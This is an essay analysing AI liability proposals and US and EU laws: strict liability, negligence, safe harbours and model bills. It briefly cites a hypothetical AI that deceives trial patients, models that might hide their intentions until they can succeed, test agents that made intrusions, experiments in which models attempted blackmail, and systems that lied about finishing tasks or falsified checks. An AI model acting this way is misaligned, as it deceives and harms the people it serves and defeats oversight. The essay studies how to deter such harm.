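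Courts can allow punitive damages above a single-digit ratio. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a case with $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. That reasoning seems to help Weil because it lets a court consider harm that didn't happen. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion represents danger to such people, so this limit looks like a harder obstacle than the ratio.

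Weil's main answer to the legal difficulties is legislation. A state can abolish the malice requirement for AI cases, and a statute could also give developers the fair warning that due process requires. A legislature can act before the first accident, whereas courts must wait for a case. This seems right, but a state legislature can't overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution, and fair warning doesn't answer the objection in *Philip Morris*. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil discusses putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. A trial participant with a $100,000 injury would then not collect the full $20 million, but the award would still punish the developer for endangering other people.

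### Asking a jury for the odds of a catastrophe

The clinical-trial example does not explain how the jury arrived at 0.2%. Real jurors would hear experts for each side give very different figures. Weil calls this a formidable challenge and suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. For each way the system might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if capable. Adding up the expected harm from each would give a lower bound for N, since the evaluators will have missed some possibilities.

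Weil replies to sceptics that any serious policy needs an estimate of the risk. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to make one too, must also decide which precautions to require, and has to do all this earlier than a jury, which at least knows how the system failed. But, as Weil recognises, the jury has to estimate the danger as a reasonable developer would have seen it before deployment, so it can use the accident only as a clue to what the developer should have known. Jurors who had just spent weeks hearing about the accident would find that difficult.

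Weil also argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. If half of all juries awarded $100 million and the other half $3.9 billion, the average would be the correct $2 billion. But if judges or bankruptcy limited every award to $1 billion, the average would fall to $550 million. The limit lowers high awards without raising low ones, so it reduces deterrence more when juries disagree more.

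The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a formula that would take most of the discretion over punitive damages away from juries. Damages would increase with the number of danger signs from a fixed list that applied to the accident. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it gives every sign equal weight and because many of the signs are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula that legislators could write into a statute, but he doesn't think the science is ready for one.

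In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that this much guesswork would make developers more careful. He argues that courts' estimates would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know, and that developers might decide strong legal teams were a less risky investment than safety. He would rather developers paid the government a compulsory, risk-based fee in advance. Weil also wants compulsory insurance, partly because an insurer may worry about dangers that a developer's managers dismiss.

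### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil accepts that his scheme fails if catastrophes arrive without near misses. A system capable of causing a catastrophe may also be capable of hiding its intentions until it can succeed, in which case nobody has a smaller injury to sue over. But he argues that near misses are reasonably likely. Some systems will have only a narrow or short-term goal, like finishing the clinical trial, which getting caught afterwards wouldn't affect. Others will try something ambitious and fail, perhaps scamming people online for resources before being shut down. And even if a particular system would give no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer can't be sure which version it has built.

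He also points out that liability can deter developers even if no near miss or lawsuit ever happens. If they expect that a dangerous system would probably harm somebody on a small scale first, they have a reason to make it safe.

The 2026 intrusions by AI agents undergoing tests support Weil's view to some extent, because they were failures of the right general kind and came before any catastrophe. We can infer much less from them about a terrorist group using a model to make a biological weapon. The group's failed attempts might injure nobody and never be discovered, so the attack itself might be the first event anyone could sue over. If there were strong reasons to expect few warnings, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the US does for new drugs.

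Developers might also respond by eliminating the small failures but not the large risk. The clinical-trial company could train its system never to lie to patients but leave in place whatever leads it to deceive people in pursuit of a goal. Weil worries about this, and his formula partly guards against it. If the company halves the chance of a near miss while the chance of catastrophe stays the same, CT halves, and any near miss that still occurs carries twice the punitive damages. The company's expected bill stays at $2 billion. Again, this works only if juries use expected harm. If they use actual harm, the award doesn't change when near misses become rarer, and the company saves $1 billion by hiding the problem.

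Even on the better reading, the protection fails if near misses become too rare. If the company cut the chance of a near miss to 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, which few companies could pay. If it eliminated near misses, there would be no award. The elasticities don't solve this problem, because they affect only how plaintiffs share N.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, lists further gaps. Safety research helps every developer, so each will do too little of it even if required to pay for all the harm its own systems cause. A strict regime in one country may push development into another, where the first country's courts can't easily collect damages. Government officials respond more to politics than to damages, so liability would have little effect if a state took over the leading AI companies.

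### A model bill for the states

The Future of Life Institute has turned part of this view into a model bill that any state could pass. The institute published the bill, Alex Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, in July 2026. It would classify frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity when a model causes catastrophic harm and make the developer strictly liable for that harm.

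The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whether from a single event or in total over any 12 months. The bill applies to general-purpose models that exceed the computing threshold in California's and New York's laws and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and a developer couldn't argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Businesses that only use or distribute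 a model would be exempt, and developers couldn't pass the cost on to them by contract.

The bill would help the family of the hospital patient in the earlier worm example. If the worm had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, the family would no longer need to prove that the developer was careless, even though nobody had sold the model. They would still have to prove that the model caused the death.

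The bill would give the participants in Weil's clinical trial nothing new, because a hundred injuries fall well short of its threshold of 500 and the institute's summary includes no punitive damages for near misses. The bill therefore helps most with disasters that are large enough to reach the threshold but small enough for the developer to pay for. In 2024, when Anthropic favoured holding developers liable only after an actual catastrophe, Weil objected that this couldn't deter harms too large to compensate. His objection also applies to the institute's bill, even though the bill, unlike Anthropic's proposal, doesn't require proof that the developer fell short of good practice.

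Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability would make people pay for insurance that duplicates cover they already have, and that the extra cost could exceed the safety benefit. Restricting the bill to catastrophes should add much less of that cost. For smaller harms, the institute offers a separate model bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which would bring frontier models under states' existing product liability laws. In Congress, a House Democrat released a draft bill on October 7 to help people harmed by AI sue its developers, as Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

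### The European directive

The European Union's enacted law goes further, though it was written with ordinary product injuries in mind. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

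A European participant in Weil's clinical trial could probably recover the $100,000, since nobody expects a recruitment system to trick patients into taking a dangerous drug. The directive has no equivalent of the $20 million, because it provides only for compensation. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. Businesses can't claim under it, so a company ruined by a cyberattack would have to sue on some other basis.

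The directive also has a defence that undermines Weil's main reason for wanting strict liability. A manufacturer generally isn't liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer could still be liable for a danger that it knew about and couldn't fix, but it would have less reason to search for undiscovered dangers. A manufacturer also isn't liable for a product it never put on the market, so the directive wouldn't cover a model that escaped during internal testing.

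## The view that lawsuits help but safety rules must do the main work

Ordinary negligence law covers a model that escapes during a developer's own tests, while the European directive doesn't. Ramakrishnan cites this breadth as one reason to base AI liability on negligence instead of the stricter rules that Weil wants. But he thinks lawsuits can't be the main way to prevent a catastrophe and may in some ways make one more likely. So he wants rules that require developers to look for dangers, and outsiders with the power to check that they do.

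His view has shifted since September 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, and that the US should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought those capabilities were emerging. Van der Merwe and colleagues, including him, had already written in May 2024 that if society had to choose between regulation and tort law, it should probably choose regulation.

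### What negligence suits do well

Developers use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research, and Ramakrishnan says they might also use them to trade on financial markets. Neither use involves a customer, but the developer still owes reasonable care to anyone it foreseeably endangers, just as it does when it sells access to a model, publishes the weights or gives a few organisations early access.

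Negligence law can also take account of a model's benefits. Suppose a model teaches a beginner enough coding to break into a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the same lessons are useful to others. Weil's supporters could answer that strict liability should apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan replies that the line is hard to draw. The capabilities to attack a power grid, find flaws in complicated software and find flaws in simple software differ mainly in how much risk they create and how strong a reason a developer needs to release them, and a court that weighs those factors to draw the line is already doing a negligence analysis.

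The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects how freely a developer lets its model answer ordinary questions, such as which doses of a common medicine are safe or unsafe. Most of the benefit of a good answer goes to the user, so a developer that must pay whenever somebody uses an answer to harm himself has a reason to make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision to answer was unreasonable. Weil would rather keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits, but a general subsidy for AI wouldn't change this decision, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answers would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could run one.

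Suits can also expose how a company behaves, because plaintiffs must look for evidence of carelessness. Adam Raine's family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI says its testing was thorough. The family made these claims before discovery, so internal documents could still confirm or refute them. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car recalls.

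Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who says several empirical studies found that the risk of reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they stand to lose. At least one of the studies Fitzpatrick cites is about criminal fraud, where the victims are often people the company wants to keep doing business with. A frontier developer whose model injured strangers might lose fewer customers.

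Liability also depends on each company's own estimate of the danger, a weakness that publicity would not fix. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the company most eager to release a model may simply be the one that most underestimates the risk. If five developers build equally dangerous models and four overestimate the danger, the fifth will release first and worry least about being sued. A rule that requires the same precaution from all five doesn't depend on their estimates. Rules can also cover harms that courts rarely compensate, such as interference in an election.

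### Why a developer might avoid looking for danger

A company learns about dangers by testing for them, and a plaintiff's lawyer may later read the test records. A good record helps show that the company took care, but it can also help prove that the model caused the injury. It can also show that managers knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages.

This could stop a company from doing a study it would otherwise have done. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that carries a 1% risk of $1 billion in harm. A study costing $1 million would find the flaw and bring the company $3 million in other benefits, such as a better product. Without the threat of lawsuits, the company would do the study and gain $2 million.

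Now suppose victims can sue, with the 24% chance of winning from the earlier example. If the company skips the study, it expects to pay $2.4 million in damages. If it does the study and leaves the flaw alone, the written findings might raise the victims' chance to 60% and lead the jury to double the award, for an expected cost of $12 million. If the repair costs $8 million, the company would therefore make it, and would end up $6 million worse off after counting the $2 million gain from the study. Skipping the study saves the company $3.6 million, even though the study and repair together would have prevented $10 million in expected harm.

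If the repair cost less than $4.4 million, the company would be better off doing the study. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest for dangers that are expensive to fix, such as a flaw that would force a developer to delay a major release. Courts could weaken this incentive by treating the failure to test as carelessness in itself. If that raised the victims' chance of winning from 24% to 60%, the expected damages would rise to $6 million, and the company would no longer gain by avoiding the study. But a plaintiff may struggle to show what a study that was never done would have revealed.

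Many makers of dangerous products face this temptation, but regulators can order some of them to test anyway, as the US Environmental Protection Agency can with chemical makers. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for frontier AI because regulators have less power to demand tests and society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, and could count this work as evidence of reasonable care. They also suggested replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks, so that a developer couldn't escape liability by leaving no record of its carelessness. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability would solve part of the problem at most. Even under strict liability, evidence that managers knew of a danger can increase the award, and evidence of causation becomes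 more damaging because the plaintiff has fewer other things to prove. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that would connect it to a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Negligence law gives the developer some reason to avoid this riskier kind of release, because a careless decision to publish could itself be negligent, but strict liability adds no such reason.

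There is little direct evidence that AI developers are suppressing information for fear of lawsuits. Ramakrishnan relies on economic reasoning and on scholarship about other products, including Wendy Wagner's 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. Some of the facts he reports suggest that developers do disclose unfavorable information. In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic has published experiments in which models attempted blackmail. Several companies told METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that their systems had lied about finishing tasks or falsified checks on their work.

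The threat of lawsuits hasn't silenced these companies. But most of those disclosures describe tests in which nobody was injured, so they gave nobody grounds to sue. A company has more to lose by disclosing that its model may have contributed to an actual death. Outsiders also can't count the studies a company decided not to do. The argument seems sound as an account of incentives, but nobody has shown how large the effect is.

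### Gambling to survive after a disaster

Ramakrishnan also worries about a developer that has already caused enormous harm. The lawsuits may take years, and the company keeps operating in the meantime. If it expects the damages to exceed everything it owns, its shareholders have little left to lose. They may then favour a desperate bet that could earn enough to pay the victims and save the company, a strategy known as gambling for resurrection.

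Suppose the developer has $50 billion and expects to owe $200 billion. If it waits for judgment, the victims get the $50 billion and the shareholders get nothing. Instead, it could spend $40 billion rushing out a much more powerful model, with a 10% chance of earning $300 billion. This is a bad investment, since the expected return is only $30 billion. But if it succeeds, the company has $310 billion, pays the victims in full and keeps $110 billion. The shareholders' expected gain is therefore $11 billion. If the bet fails, the victims get $10 billion instead of $50 billion. And if the rushed model causes a second disaster, the shareholders lose nothing more, because the company was already bankrupt.

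The bet is much less attractive if the company might win in court. With an even chance of owing nothing, the shareholders could expect $25 billion by waiting and $25.5 billion by gambling. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is somewhat safer than strict liability here because a careful developer has some hope of winning. Further recklessness might also turn the jury against the company. Bankruptcy could restrain the company too, since creditors can ask the court to block unusual spending. But a company that still has cash may not file until it has lost the lawsuits.

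The prospect of a government rescue might not remove the temptation. Ramakrishnan notes that directors and officers make these decisions, and that they generally stand to lose much more money, and perhaps more status and power, if the company becomes insolvent than if it survives.

Ramakrishnan supports this argument with economic theory and gives no example of an AI developer behaving this way. The best-known cases come from American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. Some had lost all their capital, but regulators let them stay open, and they put depositors' money into much riskier investments. They could keep raising money because the federal government insured their deposits. A developer facing ruinous damages would have to persuade private investors to fund its gamble, or already have enough cash. The largest developers might well have enough, and investors might fund the gamble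 if they believed the next model could be worth hundreds of billions.

### Ramakrishnan's proposed repairs

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or hadn't taken reasonable steps to do so. It would also owe more if it hadn't hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk periodically. The extra damages could go to the plaintiff or the government.

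These damages would have to be large. In the example of the hidden flaw, the developer saved $3.6 million by not looking. To remove that saving, a court would have to add $1.5 billion to the $1 billion in compensation, because the accident had only a 1% chance of happening and the victims had a 24% chance of winning. Extra damages add no deterrence once the compensation alone would bankrupt the company.

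Personal liability could help here. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not employed independent experts, its directors and officers would have to compensate the victims out of their own money. They could cover at most a small part of a $200 billion loss, but an executive who might lose a personal fortune has a strong reason to approve an audit that costs the company a few million dollars, even if the company itself has nothing more to lose. This could fail if the company promised to reimburse its executives or bought insurance for them, as companies commonly do, so a statute would probably have to restrict both. Once a catastrophe had exposed the executives to ruin, they might also have their own reasons to gamble.

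Ramakrishnan thinks these measures are worth considering but probably not enough. Each one applies only after a plaintiff has won, so a developer that doesn't expect to be caught can ignore it. A legal duty to investigate, with independent checks on the work, would apply even if nobody sued.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill.

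Confidentiality should make developers somewhat more willing to report, because the state won't release their reports to journalists. But the exemption from public records requests doesn't by itself stop an injured person's lawyer from demanding the underlying assessment from the developer in discovery, so developers still have an incentive not to write one.

As Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains, a large developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required report or makes a prohibited statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Whistleblowers can sue to enforce their protections under SB 53, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can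 obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees. Accident victims can't sue under the law and would have to bring an ordinary tort claim.

Earlier versions of the law were stricter. One draft, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have required audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. According to a California Legislature analysis of later amendments, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so developers don't have to report some of the near misses that Weil thinks are the best warning of a catastrophe.

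New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, normally within 72 hours, which is much faster than in California. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the act and that the governor planned an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March 2026 amendment reduced them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither the act nor California's law requires an independent audit, so the federal deadline for hiring outside auditors goes further than both.

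The fines are small for companies of this size. At the $500 million threshold for a large developer, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation is 0.6%. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Penalties could add up if a company committed many violations, and bad publicity from an enforcement action might cost it more than the fine.

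Suppose the developer in the hidden-flaw example had promised in its framework to do the study it skipped. Even if it were certain to pay a $1 million fine, it would be $2.6 million better off without the study. The $10 million penalty in the earlier version of SB 53 would have made skipping the study more expensive than doing it, if the company thought it had more than a 36% chance of having to pay. A developer whose framework had promised no such study might owe nothing under either version.

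These laws may have more effect by making lawsuits easier. The text of New York's amendment, published by the New York State Senate, includes a finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. California's law contains a similar finding. A plaintiff could cite either finding if a developer argues that it owed the public no duty of care, though neither creates a right to sue.

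### Weil's reply

Weil argues that agencies are badly placed to write and continually update safety rules because developers understand frontier models much better. Some rules will probably be too strict and others too lax. If developers expected to pay for the harm, they would probably take the precautions that clearly justify their cost even without rules. For other precautions, a regulator has to guess how much each rule would reduce risk and how much useful innovation it would prevent.

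Weil contrasts AI with nuclear power. Engineers know how to build a safe reactor, so a regulator can tell operators what to do. Nobody knows how to make an extremely capable AI system safe, and Weil thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say regulators can fall behind a fast-moving technology and be influenced by the industry, and that courts across many states may be harder to lobby than a single agency.

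This objection is strong against rules that tell developers how to build a model, but weaker against the rules Ramakrishnan cares most about. A regulator doesn't need to know how to make a model safe to require the developer to test it, report the results and let independent experts examine the work. Ramakrishnan argues that learning more about the risks may be the most urgent task of frontier AI governance, and he expects lawsuits to hinder it. The regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a superficial test or an auditor who defers to the developer. Otherwise, developers could satisfy the rules with paperwork.

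Regulation can be slow. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about eighteen months before it takes effect, and the act mostly requires disclosure. But a lawsuit often takes several years to reach a final judgment and can't begin until somebody has been hurt. Weil answers that legislators should settle the liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. His approach therefore also depends on timely legislation.

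Weil also accepts that some dangers need direct regulation. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a model that causes a disaster. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable for such a distant result. Weil thinks this may justify some regulation of open releases. He also sees a case for combining security rules with government help, because a private developer may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model, however much it would owe in damages.

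## The view that liability should be limited

Weil and Ramakrishnan worry mainly that developers will take too little care, while others worry that lawsuits will keep useful products off the market. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that innovative technologies in the United States very often have limited liability. His examples include Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media. The list leaves out cars and most medicines, which thrived under ordinary liability, so it doesn't show that limits are necessary.

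Software never got a general exemption from liability, but Ball thinks suing over it has still been difficult. Companies disclaim liability in their terms of service, much of the harm isn't physical, and lawyers have struggled to say what careful programming requires. He doubts that AI developers can rely on these obstacles for long, because judges can extend liability to them without new legislation, so he thinks developers should look for a compromise.

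### How lawsuits could deter too much

A jury hears about a safety decision only when something has gone wrong. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who judged before any flood thought one was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who knew that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking the precaution.

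Wrongful findings of negligence can stop a careful developer from offering a useful service. Suppose a model that answers medical questions brings society $1 billion a year in benefits, of which the developer keeps $100 million, and causes $200 million a year in harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The developer isn't negligent, but if juries wrongly found that it was for 30% of the harm, it would expect to pay $60 million a year in damages. If it also had $50 million in legal costs, it would lose money and withdraw the service, and society would lose $800 million a year in net benefits.

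The example depends on a thin profit margin and on victims who sue. A developer would carry on if it kept $300 million or if most of its victims did not sue. Still, frontier developers are unusually exposed to mistaken verdicts, because hundreds of millions of people may use the same model for almost anything a person can do on a computer. Even a very low rate of harm would produce many possible plaintiffs.

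Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, doubts that states and their courts can handle AI liability well. According to Weil, who wrote a reply to him, Frazier thinks the norms of AI development are too new for existing tort law, that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that conflicting state rules would hurt small developers most. Weil answers that the basic elements of negligence vary little between states, and that strict liability doesn't give companies a list of requirements that could conflict from state to state.

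Weil's answer is fairly convincing about the written law, though two juries can still reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. The point about small developers matters less here because California's and New York's main duties apply only to large developers. Even for disclosure and audit rules, the conflict between states may be shrinking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing a template that has effectively become a national standard, while differing on audits, whistleblowers and which agencies are in charge.

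### Contracts, caps and certification

Ball's most unusual suggestion is that businesses using AI agents should agree with the developer in advance on who pays for which losses. AI systems acting for each side would negotiate the terms. The developer might promise a florist millions of dollars in cover beyond the florist's own insurance, but offer a hospital much less because its use is riskier. Legislators could set minimum terms, and private bodies could settle disputes. Developers that took part would get protection from tort claims.

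In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that the harder question is what a careless developer owes a stranger who never signed a contract with it. Ball would let contracts provide for bystanders. That wouldn't help the hospital patient in the earlier worm example, because the worm escaped from an internal test and there was no customer to make a contract with. Ball himself says contracts wouldn't suit catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a drug company accidentally starts while using AI in its research.

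A simpler option is a cap on damages. Victims still sue and prove their case, but the law limits what they can collect. California has capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases since 1975, and Congress has capped what the nuclear industry owes for an accident. A cap makes a company's largest possible liability more predictable, which helps it buy insurance, but it removes liability as a reason to prevent harm above the limit. In the earlier example of a 1% risk of a $40 billion accident, a measure that halved the risk saved the developer $48 million in expected damages. With a $1 billion cap, it would save only $1.2 million.

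Ball's main proposal, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. The government would authorise several competing private bodies to oversee developers, and each body would set its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose to join one. If the body verified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of its models. A developer that didn't join would remain under ordinary law.

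The oversight would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because Ball thinks individual models change too quickly to regulate one by one. The protection from liability would cover only harm caused by users' misuse, so the patient's family in the worm example could still sue. But the victims of a terrorist who built a weapon with a certified developer's model would probably lose their claim against the developer.

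### What California enacted

Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored a California bill based on a similar idea. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original version would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would also have protected businesses that used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and puts its cars on the road anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the company or the developer.

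Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, and so did trade groups that might have been expected to welcome the protection. TechNet, a technology industry association, wanted California to use established standards bodies. The state's Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome this presumption with evidence, and plaintiffs have to prove carelessness anyway, so this version would have protected developers much less.

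Later amendments dropped the presumption too, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done under a standard the law identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

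The bill as signed no longer includes any immunity or presumption. A developer can offer its audit as evidence of care, but the jury can disagree. This is close to what the consumer lawyers wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The companion bill may make an audit more persuasive in court.

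The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists neither OpenAI nor Anthropic among the bill's registered supporters or opponents, but both companies took clearer positions in Illinois.

### Illinois's proposed shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced as SB 3444 in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published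 a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report on its risk assessments.

Developers would have written their own protocols. The bill listed subjects to cover, such as testing and danger thresholds, but set no minimum standard for them and didn't require outside approval. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

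Oddly, the threshold would have protected developers from negligence suits only when the harm was large. If a careless developer's model helped somebody build a chemical weapon, the victims could have sued the developer for negligence if the weapon seriously injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100. The exception for recklessness would have preserved some deterrence. But recklessness usually involves ignoring a known danger, so the bill would also have given developers more reason not to look for dangers.

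Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported the bill and argued against inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who speaks for Anthropic on state policy, told Fortune (2026) that transparency legislation should not "provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

The bill stalled when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, and no vote had been recorded by mid-June, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly committee, so OpenAI was willing to accept compulsory audits without a liability shield. SB 315 contains what Davis Wright Tremaine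 calls a safe harbour, but this only lets developers comply with the act by meeting an equivalent standard and doesn't protect them from lawsuits by victims.

### Overriding state law

Congress could limit liability nationwide by passing a federal law that overrides state law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. Frazier supported the moratorium. Weil argued that it would leave a regulatory vacuum because Congress had a poor record of regulating technology, though he saw a reasonable case for a single federal liability rule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't abolish state negligence law by executive order.

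In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The California Assembly committee says the draft would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations twice a year. Such a law's effect on lawsuits depends on the wording of its preemption clause.

Two Supreme Court cases show how much a federal law's wording matters. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during heart treatment. Congress had barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and the Court held that this ruled out most tort claims over devices that had passed the strictest federal review, which took regulators an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a musician who lost her arm after an injection to sue the drug's maker over its federally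 approved warning label, because Congress hadn't expressly preempted such suits. An AI law that barred state "requirements" could therefore end many negligence suits without mentioning them, even if federal review of AI were much weaker than the device review in *Riegel*.

### The comparison with vaccines

Vaccines are the best precedent for limiting liability to protect a useful technology. In the early 1980s, parents sued over injuries they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When that company had production problems, the country ran short of vaccine.

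Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund. An injured person files a claim against the government and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appears within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund has paid awards that total more than $5 billion, using a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. Damages for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000. Claimants can reject an award and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they can't claim the vaccine should have had a safer design.

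In exchange for this protection, vaccine makers pay into the fund through the tax and need a federal licence before they can sell a vaccine. The Illinois bill included no fund and no approval requirement. Ball's framework includes outside verification, but its outline has no fund for victims who lose the right to sue.

Ball's own example, the Covid vaccine, shows why the quality of the fund matters. Congress had separately protected makers of emergency treatments and vaccines from almost all suits except those for wilful misconduct. Injured people had to use a different, less generous programme. By 2025 they had filed more than 13,000 Covid claims, and the programme had paid only a few dozen.

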